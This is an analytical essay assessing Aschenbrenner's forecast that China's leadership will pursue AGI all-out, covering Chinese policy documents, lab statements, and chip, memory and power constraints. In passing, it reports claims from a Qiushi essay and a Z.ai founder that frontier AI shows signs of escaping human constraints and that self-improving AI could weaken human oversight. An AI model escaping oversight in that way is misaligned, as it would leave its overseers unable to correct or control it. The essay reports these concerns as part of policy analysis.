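# Aschenbrenner's claim that the Chinese Communist Party will wake up to AGI and go all-out

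## What Aschenbrenner predicted about China in 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page series of essays online called *Situational Awareness*. The essays are mainly about how fast AI will improve and what the US government should do about it. In one chapter, he predicted that visible progress would convince the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) that machines able to do most human intellectual work were near. The Party would then commit the state's resources to building them, and he thought it had a fair chance of catching up. He wanted American labs to secure their work against spies before the Party's push began, and he expected and supported a US government AI programme, which he called the Project.

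Policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around, according to Goldman (2025), in a profile of Aschenbrenner for *Fortune*. The essays found a receptive audience. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that, after the release of ChatGPT, the idea that whoever reached advanced AI first would gain lasting dominance had become popular in US policy circles.

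### The author and his stake

In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the different account he gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He said he had written a memo calling the company's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient" and, after a security incident, had sent it to members of the board. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for that, and later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. The memo warned of theft by the CCP in particular, and he says the human resources department called it "racist" and "unconstructive", as Futurism's *Puppet Masters* reports. He said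 the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed much of what he had since said.

He also founded an investment firm, named Situational Awareness after his essays, which bets on companies that stand to gain from advanced AI. A spokesperson told Goldman that almost all his net worth was in it. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) reports that the fund lost an estimated $30 billion in July 2026 and still manages more than $10 billion, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated his forecast of rapid progress in a letter to investors of 24 November 2026, which puts "full-on superintelligence"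 in 2028. He makes money if people come to share his view of AI, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* pointed out in 2024 that he was not a disinterested party. This suspicion has less force on China because he was warning about Chinese espionage while still an employee, although some former colleagues suspect that he was already preparing the fund by then.

### The argument in five steps

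AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who uses it may mean something more modest. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which progress speeds up sharply once AI systems can do AI research themselves.

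Three kinds of asset matter in the race he describes. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a lab get more capability out of the same compute.

"AGI-pilled" is Silicon Valley slang for being convinced that AGI is possible, likely within years, and worth very large investment now. Aschenbrenner expects an AGI-pilled CCP to mount an all-out effort, in which the state pools money, chips, talent and intelligence services to build AGI. Even generous support for AI as one industry among several would not qualify.

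His argument then runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence will give whoever leads in it a decisive military advantage. This depends on how fast machine-made research turns into working weapons, and on how far behind the other side is.
2. The CCP will come to see this. For that, Chinese leaders have to draw the same lesson from AI progress as Aschenbrenner does.
3. Once it sees this, the CCP will make extraordinary efforts to compete. That depends on whether the leadership is willing to put AGI ahead of its other aims, and able to organise the push.
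4. China has a clear path, which he sums up as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Here the argument rests on Chinese chips and power supply, and on weak security at American labs.
5. So the American lead is not safe, unless those labs become much harder to rob.

The conclusion could still be true if steps 2 and 3 are wrong. Ordinary industrial espionage, or Chinese companies competing for their own reasons, might reduce the American lead even if the Politburo were focused on something else. Aschenbrenner makes the point about espionage in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he considered the labs badly exposed even to the spying already under way. He imagines that the awakening would increase the scale of that spying, with billions of dollars and thousands of employees devoted to getting inside American AI projects.

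Step 2 also has a gap, because a government can believe in AGI, and expect it to greatly improve factories and hospitals, without believing in superintelligence or the military dominance that is supposed to follow. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, gives one observer's impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If the same is true of China's leaders, they lack the motive that Aschenbrenner gives them for an all-out effort.

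### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain the first step. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, which meant guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights with a longer range at night.

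He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of technology, the same gap as in the Gulf War. The result depends heavily on that rate. If AI only doubled the pace of military research, the same lead would equal four to six years, and armies have coped with gaps of that size.

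The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of decades beats greater numbers, but it has little bearing on whether a short lead in AI would produce such a gap. The coalition already had its weapons in quantity and crews trained to use them, whereas a design from a superintelligent research team would still have to be tested and manufactured. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would also run the factories and build more of them, though he allows that unknown limits of science and "many frictions" could slow things down.

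Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has not been defeated as Iraq was, so the premise holds only if the country ahead in AI can disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely could. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the weapons, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks it plausible that a lead of only months would be enough.

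Specialists are less convinced. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan accepts that the United States and China are in a real competitive trap, in which neither wants to slow down alone. But he doubts the view, which he attributes to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among others, that passing some threshold of superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage". He reports that nuclear security people "have a very hard time getting behind that idea". This is second-hand opinion from experts on today's arsenals, while Aschenbrenner's case rests on inventions that nobody has made. Still, these experts know how much has to go right in a disarming strike, which can fail if even a handful of missiles survive.

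Other critics focus on the size of the lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, not on who reaches superintelligence first, and that American superintelligence is unlikely to disempower China if Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) puts a similar question to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose premise is much the same as Aschenbrenner's: how does a marginal advantage in a frontier model become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars? Aschenbrenner would reply that the intelligence explosion turns a small gap into a large one. That reply is coherent, and it makes the first step of the argument depend mostly on a forecast of the speed of automated AI research.

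The nuclear comparison supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than it seems to. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to nuclear analogies in AI policy generally. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, raises a narrower doubt about whether coming second to the bomb, or even third or fourth, made much difference during the Cold War. For the race to be as urgent as Aschenbrenner says, AI has to be more important than nuclear weapons, or the United States and China have to be in a struggle for survival like that of the Second World War.

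Chinese military researchers, however, seem to take part of the danger seriously. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found them worried that American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles. Their worry does not prove that such a strike would work, and it concerns something much narrower than superintelligence. But it matters for step 2, which is about belief, because Beijing might race out of fear of a decisive American advantage even if the nuclear specialists are right that no such advantage is coming.

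### Google in 2022 as a model for China

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models as comparable, at most, to those of second-tier American labs. He did not think this was much of a guide to the future, and he compared China with Google. Google looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, because it had not yet concentrated its efforts on AI. A year and a half after it "woke up", it was a very serious competitor.

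The comparison supports the sensible point that an organisation with ample resources may be behind because it has not tried very hard, in which case its present rank is a poor guide to its rank two years later. But Google's situation was unusually simple. A popular product that answered questions was a direct threat to a company that depended on search, and one management could respond by moving staff and computers between projects. Google also already had leading AI researchers and chips of its own design, while China has to work around American export controls.

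A ruling party weighs AGI against many other aims, including its own hold on power, and a company's managers don't face quite the same risk when they launch a product. Sheehan says AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most, and he describes Xi Jinping as seeing it as an enabler of a huge number of industries. The main Chinese policy of recent years is "AI+", which combines AI with manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. The leadership can therefore take AI seriously and spend heavily on it without making the single bet that Google made. Sheehan thinks American observers interpret every new result as a step toward AGI, while Chinese leaders do not.

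In some respects the comparison understates what China could do, since Google could not order new power stations or send intelligence officers after OpenAI's research. It also fits China's AI companies better than it fits the Party. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese labs, both name AGI as their goal. A lab can wake up to AGI as Google did while the state still treats it as just another promising company.

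### A forecast and a planning assumption

The strength of Aschenbrenner's claim changes within a few pages. He first writes that readers should expect extraordinary efforts "if and when" the CCP wakes up to AGI. He then advises Americans to operate on the assumption of a "full-throated" Chinese effort. Later, after listing milestones that he expects to wake the CCP up, he drops the condition and writes that the CCP "will take note".

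Aschenbrenner hedged his prediction. He wrote that the Chinese government might prove incompetent, or might decide that AI threatened its rule and stifle it with regulation, though he "wouldn't count on it". He thought that the CCP "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", and called this the saving grace for American security. He gave no more specific date for the CCP waking up to AGI than "the next few years". He claimed that China could be "in the game", but did not predict that it would win.

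The forecast and the advice need different evidence. The forecast is that the Chinese leadership will become AGI-pilled and go all-out. The relevant evidence is conduct in Beijing, such as what leaders say to one another, where the money and the chips go, and what the intelligence services are after. The advice is that the United States should prepare as if this will happen. That can be good advice even when the forecast is more likely wrong than right, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. Preparing is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of an all-out Chinese effort, *L* the loss that preparation would prevent and *C* the cost of preparing. Someone who put the chance at one in five would reject the forecast but should still prepare if the avoidable loss was more than five times the cost.

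Aschenbrenner also argued against waiting for proof because security good enough to keep a determined state away from model weights takes years to build, so a lab that started only when Beijing visibly changed course would finish too late. This is a strong argument for measures that are inexpensive or worth having anyway, such as vetting the staff who know the most valuable secrets. It is weaker for expensive measures, because the case for them depends more on *p*. The argument also treats *p* as fixed, but Chinese leaders can watch American preparations and respond to them, which could change *p*.

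## Has the Chinese leadership decided to pursue AGI?

Aschenbrenner listed the developments he expected to wake the CCP up: yearly leaps in capability, early automation of software engineering, soaring AI revenue, $10 trillion valuations, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and a broad consensus that AGI is close. As of December 2026, the first three have clearly happened. Models have improved sharply every year, AI revenue has multiplied, and coding agents do much of the programming at leading labs, including Chinese ones. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code, according to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

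The other three have happened in part at most. In October 2025 the chip designer Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, which is halfway to his mark. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, so no single cluster has cost a trillion dollars, though the whole American build-out is heading well past that. Leaders of the top American labs broadly agree that AGI is close. Elsewhere, many people dispute the date or doubt that AGI will come at all, as the writer Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on Chinese technology policy.

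If Aschenbrenner was right about what would move Beijing, there should by now be some sign of it. An all-out effort would differ from ordinary industrial policy in four ways:

- Leaders would name AGI, and not just AI, as a top national priority.
- The state would pool chips and researchers that now belong to rival companies.
- Officials would direct the research of the leading labs.
- State spending on AGI would be comparable to what American companies spend.

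The Party could keep such a decision secret for a while, but it would have more trouble hiding the movement of hundreds of thousands of chips and most of the country's best-known AI researchers.

These signs concern officials. Many founders of Chinese labs believe in AGI, but their belief is evidence about the leadership only if the leadership backs them because of it. Investors are a third group, and they can make money on a lab's shares whether or not AGI arrives.

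### The sceptical reading of Chinese policy

In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an anonymous essay written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, which ends in the Skeptic's favour. Much of the argument is about the term 通用人工智能. The Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, called for its development in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. China's top leaders had not used the term in any earlier statement. A couple of months later a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained it by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do many tasks, and described the second kind as being in its "early stages". State media often clarify Politburo statements, so the commentary is a fair guide to what officials were supposed to understand by the term.

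The Chinese bureaucracy seems to have understood "AGI" to mean something modest. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included the term in a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the processors used for AI, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, which gave the Believer better evidence. Officials from several ministries attended the launch, and the bank's chairman called large models a pillar of national security. The Skeptic replied that the promise came to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year then planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. The Chinese money also has to cover robotics, biomanufacturing,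 new materials and low-altitude aviation. The Believer could still point out that the bank gave priority to computing centres in eight national hubs.

The two sides also disagreed about Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Within weeks of his company's breakthrough in early 2025, he had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. The meetings were certainly recognition, but the most prestigious seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. The premier's annual report then promised more "AI+", along with AI-enabled phones and computers, but not a national AGI project, whether or not Liang had asked for one.

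The Skeptic's argument about chips is weaker. China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but spread them over many small sites. The Skeptic concludes that nobody with money believed in AGI. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, attributes the pattern to local governments, which raced to build data centres to meet their own targets, often without checking whether anybody needed them. This waste shows that the central government did not control the build-out, so it is little evidence of what China's leaders believed.

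Beijing's later decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 chips is more revealing. Brookings reports that it did this to favour Chinese chipmakers, after Washington had relaxed its export controls on the chips. Leaders who expected AGI within a year or two would probably have taken every chip they could get, while leaders who expected a contest lasting ten years or more might well protect their own industry first. So the limits are good evidence that the leadership doesn't see AGI as urgent, but weaker evidence that AGI isn't a long-term aim. They also fit Sheehan's view that China's leaders value AI for what it does for other industries. Brookings finds that most Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products, though Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, do talk about AGI.

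### The case that AGI is already central

On the opposing side, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that the Party wants both AGI and applications, and that each helps the other. Putting AI into factories and public services brings in revenue and political support, while frontier research frees China from foreign technology and keeps a path to AGI open. On this view, "AI+" is part of the AGI strategy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set "AI+" milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

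Chinese state support for general AI research predates ChatGPT. A 2017 national AI plan listed theories of general AI among its research goals. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two central ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power and explore "new paths" to AGI, and in April 2025 Shanghai started its own programme. The Beijing institute's mandate is hard to explain if 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") never meant more than a versatile chatbot.

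That same month Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture. Qian reports that Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also operate in and adapt to the real world, including human society. The Politburo has therefore heard from a scientist who takes AGI seriously, but Xi's reported remarks concern AI in general, so the Jamestown Foundation could only call them a "tacit endorsement" of AGI.

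William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a related view by studying one city. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) describes plans to spread AI through Wuhan's industry, commerce and public administration, where it would learn from real-world data. They saw this as an alternative route to AGI that depends less on ever larger language models. If they are right, Western analysts who look only for giant computing clusters could miss a serious Chinese effort.

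Qian finds that many Chinese scientists have similar views. They expect human-level AI to need a model of how the physical world behaves, a body to act with, and a way to improve from the results of its actions. China's shortage of chips and strength in robotics both give them reasons to prefer this theory, in which chips matter less. But improving this way would be much slower than software rewriting software. This route therefore makes it more plausible that China is pursuing AGI, but less plausible that it is trying to get there as fast as possible.

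Jamestown and CSET show that AGI has had official support in China for years, and that enthusiasm for applications does not mean that leaders have rejected it. They offer less evidence that it is a top priority. Provincial competitions and subsidies for "general AI" cost little, and local officials have good reason to use a fashionable phrase. Jamestown also cites Eddie Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty as a sign of the Party-state's thinking, but Wu runs a company that sells cloud computing. And if using AI in factories counts as pursuing AGI, almost any Chinese technology policy would be evidence that China is pursuing it.

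### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The clearest official mention of AGI since 2023 is in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, which sets priorities up to 2030. The planners encourage work on several kinds of AI and tell researchers to "explore pathways" toward 通用人工智能. Qian, who opens her essay with this passage, argues that the term is now less ambiguous because the next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). Costigan, writing in DigiChina, still translates the term as "general-purpose AI". Qian has the better argument, since on Costigan's reading the planners would be listing nearly the same thing twice.

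Even so, "explore" is a mild instruction. The plan mentions AGI only once, and not in its executive summary, while the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention it at all. Costigan infers that officials regard AGI as a project for later years. By contrast, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

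The plan does provide for a national computing network and for exploring "ultra-large" clusters, which looks like pooling chips. Schaefer explains the network as a way to reduce waste by sending work to data centres that stand half idle. The network would also be useful to a government that later wanted to concentrate its computing power, so it is worth watching.

The planners have moved away from directing research centrally. Ben Murphy of CSET notes that they offer leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical routes, even in state-funded projects. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes incentives such as cheap power for data centres that use Chinese chips and a proposed 20% advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Companies follow the state's wishes because doing so is profitable, but they still choose which models to build.

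State money for technology is abundant, but it is spread across every sort of technology, and little of it is for AGI in particular. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks want to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%.

### What the labs and their investors believe

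Chinese labs are much closer than the government to Aschenbrenner's way of thinking. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors behind closed doors for nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm it, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026), but 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, obtained the text, and an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for it. The wording is less certain than the gist because software transcribed the recording and an AI tidied up the result, and 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, could find no public copy of the audio.

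In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek works only on the main line toward AGI and treats products as by-products. He describes progress in stages, with step-by-step reasoning in 2025, agents in 2026, and then continual learning, meaning a model that keeps learning after its release. After that he expects a "singularity", when a model can do everything people can and develops its own successor. Robots come later still. His singularity is very close to Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, and putting robots after it reverses the order expected by the scientists Qian describes who think AI needs a body first.

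More than a year after he met Xi, Liang also complained that only a lack of computing power kept DeepSeek from training larger models. He thought China had too many companies building basic models, which scattered resources and wasted some of them, and he expected market competition to reduce them to three or four. If the state had been making an all-out effort, it would have supplied China's best-known AGI lab with the chips it needed and consolidated the industry itself.

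Other labs now speak openly about AI that improves itself. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warns that it could weaken human oversight (Li 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, while Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chorzempa told Thompson that he thinks Chinese firms are more convinced of AGI than most people believe, and that he is an outlier in this. The labs' statements have made his view easier to defend. He adds that the labs see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard work on safety to the Americans and borrow the results.

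Some labs do research relevant to AGI without using the term. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Its researchers presented this in the language of "AI+" and did not mention recursive self-improvement. So a search of official documents for "AGI" will miss some relevant research. The term can also be used for things that have little to do with developing AGI. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a hobbyists' site called "Way to AGI", with over two million visitors, where the term is mostly a label for courses on making money from chatbots.

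Investors have changed their minds faster than anyone else. In early 2025, DeepSeek aside, none of the main Chinese AI start-ups was worth more than $3.3 billion, according to ChinaTalk. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), and by July it was seeking more at a valuation of about $71 billion (林, 2026, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*). By October the new round had grown to at least $12 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). The June investors included a national AI fund, so the state now has a stake in a company that openly pursues AGI. But the state was one backer among many. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan, more than any other investor, and Tencent, JD.com and NetEase also invested.

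### A warning in the Party's theory journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI signed 青原 (Qing Yuan). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

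Readers disagree about how much authority the warning has. Some take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy. Some also translate 智能爆发 more loosely as "intelligence burst", which would make it a less clear reference to the theory that Aschenbrenner holds. The context favours the stronger translation, since 青原 also says that AI can improve itself and that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution. The essay quotes Xi's July speech on AI governance at length, but the sentence about human survival is not a quotation from him.

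Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, ran an extract that kept the warning word for word, so its editors evidently did not consider it a mistake. But a reprint by the same publisher is not evidence of what the Politburo thinks, and the original essay came out three days before Xi met President Trump, when Beijing had reason to appear responsible.

Aschenbrenner assumed that leaders who understood AGI would race for it. But 青原 takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously and concludes that AI must stay under human control and that countries should cooperate. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, also covers loss of control, according to an interview with the AI policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026). Beijing has slowed AI companies before. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months for a licence to offer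 its chatbot to the public.

Still, a cautious leadership might move fast. 青原 does not call for a slowdown, asks governments to leave companies room to experiment, and attacks American export controls. A leadership that feared uncontrolled AI might decide that the safest AGI would be its own, built under Party supervision. It might also put the labs under central direction for safety, which from outside would look much like the start of a race. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was weighing limits on foreign access to China's best open models, which could be read as either a safety measure or a step in a race. As the Believer remarks in ChinaTalk's debate, nobody worries about extinction from a technology they think will never work. The *Qiushi* essay therefore makes it a little more likely that senior people in the Party take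 superintelligence seriously, but it does not show what they would do about it.

### The awakening that *AI 2027* dated to mid-2026

Aschenbrenner gave no year for when the Party would wake up to AGI, but *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts it in mid-2026. In the scenario, China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits fully to AGI. The state begins to nationalise AI research, and the best researchers join a collective under one company. The collective soon has nearly half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new AI chips go to one giant site beside a nuclear power station.

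Nationalisation and a merger of the top labs were the easiest parts of the scenario to check, and neither has happened. In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek was instead raising private money and preparing to list its shares, and Liang had just been complaining about scattered resources. Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other parts of the tech industry starting to build their own models that autumn, as if Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash had all decided to take on OpenAI.

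The scenario was more accurate about the leadership's growing attention to AI, and it was offered as one plausible course of events, so missing a date by some months would not discredit the idea. But China has not moved even partway toward the centralised project it described. Chinese labs have multiplied, planners have promised companies more freedom, and the government has turned away some American chips. Aschenbrenner gave no date, so his claim could still prove true if the leadership changes course in 2027 or later. It is less likely than it was in 2024, because several of the events he expected to alert Beijing to AGI have happened and the government has so far responded by expanding its industrial policy.

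## Could China catch up by building compute and stealing research?

A Chinese government that did go all-out would still need enough chips, electricity and research to catch up, and Aschenbrenner thought it could get all three.

### Are 7nm chips good enough?

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, with a length in nanometres. The length no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. When Aschenbrenner wrote, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, had reached 7nm, while TSMC in Taiwan was making 3nm chips. Getting far below 7nm is difficult without machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep those machines out of China.

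Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "7nm is enough!" Nvidia's A100 was a successful 7nm AI chip, and he thought most of the later gains had come from better design. For price, he cited Huawei's Ascend 910B, which cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100. Nvidia's newer H100 was about three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000. An A100's worth of computing therefore cost $17,000 from Huawei and roughly $6,700 to $8,300 from Nvidia, so China paid 2 to 2.6 times as much.

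He argued in a footnote that China could cope with a much bigger gap, because manufacturing chips is a small part of a data centre's cost. By his figures, fabrication, memory and packaging make up less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia GPU, and GPUs make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most 10 to 12% of the total. If manufacturing costs tripled and the GPU maker's margin stayed the same in dollars, the data centre would cost at most 20 to 24% more.

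Aschenbrenner also thought China could afford chips ten times as expensive "without hugely increasing datacenter costs". This is true if only the logic, the silicon that does the arithmetic, becomes ten times as expensive. Logic is under 5% of a GPU's price, so a tenfold rise adds at most 27% to the cost of a data centre. If memory and packaging also cost ten times as much, the data centre costs about twice as much. A determined state could pay that too, although weaker chips also need more electricity and networking, as he acknowledged.

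Aschenbrenner's price comparison has held up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates that Nvidia's best chip in wide use offers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, if the Huawei chip sells for around $20,000. But a tolerable price won't help China much if it can't get enough chips. Aschenbrenner called the quantity China could produce a "critical open question", but guessed there was a very reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years.

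### How many chips China can make

Some of Aschenbrenner's evidence that China could manufacture AI chips actually showed that it was buying them from abroad. He described Huawei's 910B as an SMIC product, but 3DTested, a hardware site, refers to versions from both SMIC and TSMC. The Decoder reports that Huawei got around export controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several.) Huawei drew on this stock for its 2024 and 2025 production. When engineers took apart its leading 2025 chip, the 910C, they found TSMC logic and South Korean memory, according to Epoch AI.

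SMIC has since expanded. In 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck, with capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year and 80,000 in 2027. But SMIC is still less efficient than TSMC. Tom's Hardware reports that it gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer, and that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with about three months for a similar TSMC chip.

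The tightest limit is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Aschenbrenner remarked in a 2024 footnote that China still used Western HBM, which "for some reason" was not under export control. The US imposed controls that December, after Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

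Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia, especially after an adjustment for the power of each chip:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output, counted in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's 2026 output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of the estimate. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory and were designed for the stage when a model processes a user's prompt, not for training.

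Counting producers other than Huawei and Nvidia would not obviously favour China. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's rival Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Cambricon also needs scarce memory. On the American side, Google designs its own chips.

An all-out effort could improve these numbers, though probably not quickly. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's. Even under very optimistic assumptions about the growth of Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of only 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

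Beijing could get more chips right away by loosening its own limits on imports of Nvidia's H200. Those limits are one reason Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, a figure given by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing could also pool the chips it has. On paper, one year of Huawei's Ascend output equals almost nine of the 100,000-GPU clusters that American companies were building in 2024. But training on Ascend chips is hard. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run.

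### Electricity and money

Aschenbrenner expected power to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. He thought a trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts (GW). He pointed out that China had built roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American capacity is over 1,200 GW, so China was adding more than 120 GW a year.

Aschenbrenner was right about China's ability to build power stations, but electricity has not been what limits its AI compute. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 draws a generous 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, together they will need 3 GW. China adds that much generation in a few weeks, even allowing for solar and wind farms that produce well below their capacity. Its half-idle data centres have power too, but they are too scattered for a lab to train a frontier model on them.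 Electricity may yet become the limit for American companies, which have far more chips to run. China's advantage would then matter a great deal, provided it could solve its memory problem first.

Chinese companies also spend much less. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four American companies' $650 billion for 2026 averages more than $160 billion each. A government convinced that AGI was near could make up much of the difference, but it would then be bidding for the same scarce memory.

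The "outbuild" half of Aschenbrenner's route has not worked so far. His forecast depended on a mobilisation that has not happened, and "a few years" have not quite passed. But he presented chips as a problem that money could solve, and the obstacle has turned out to be a component that China cannot yet make in large quantities at any price.

### Why stolen research might matter more

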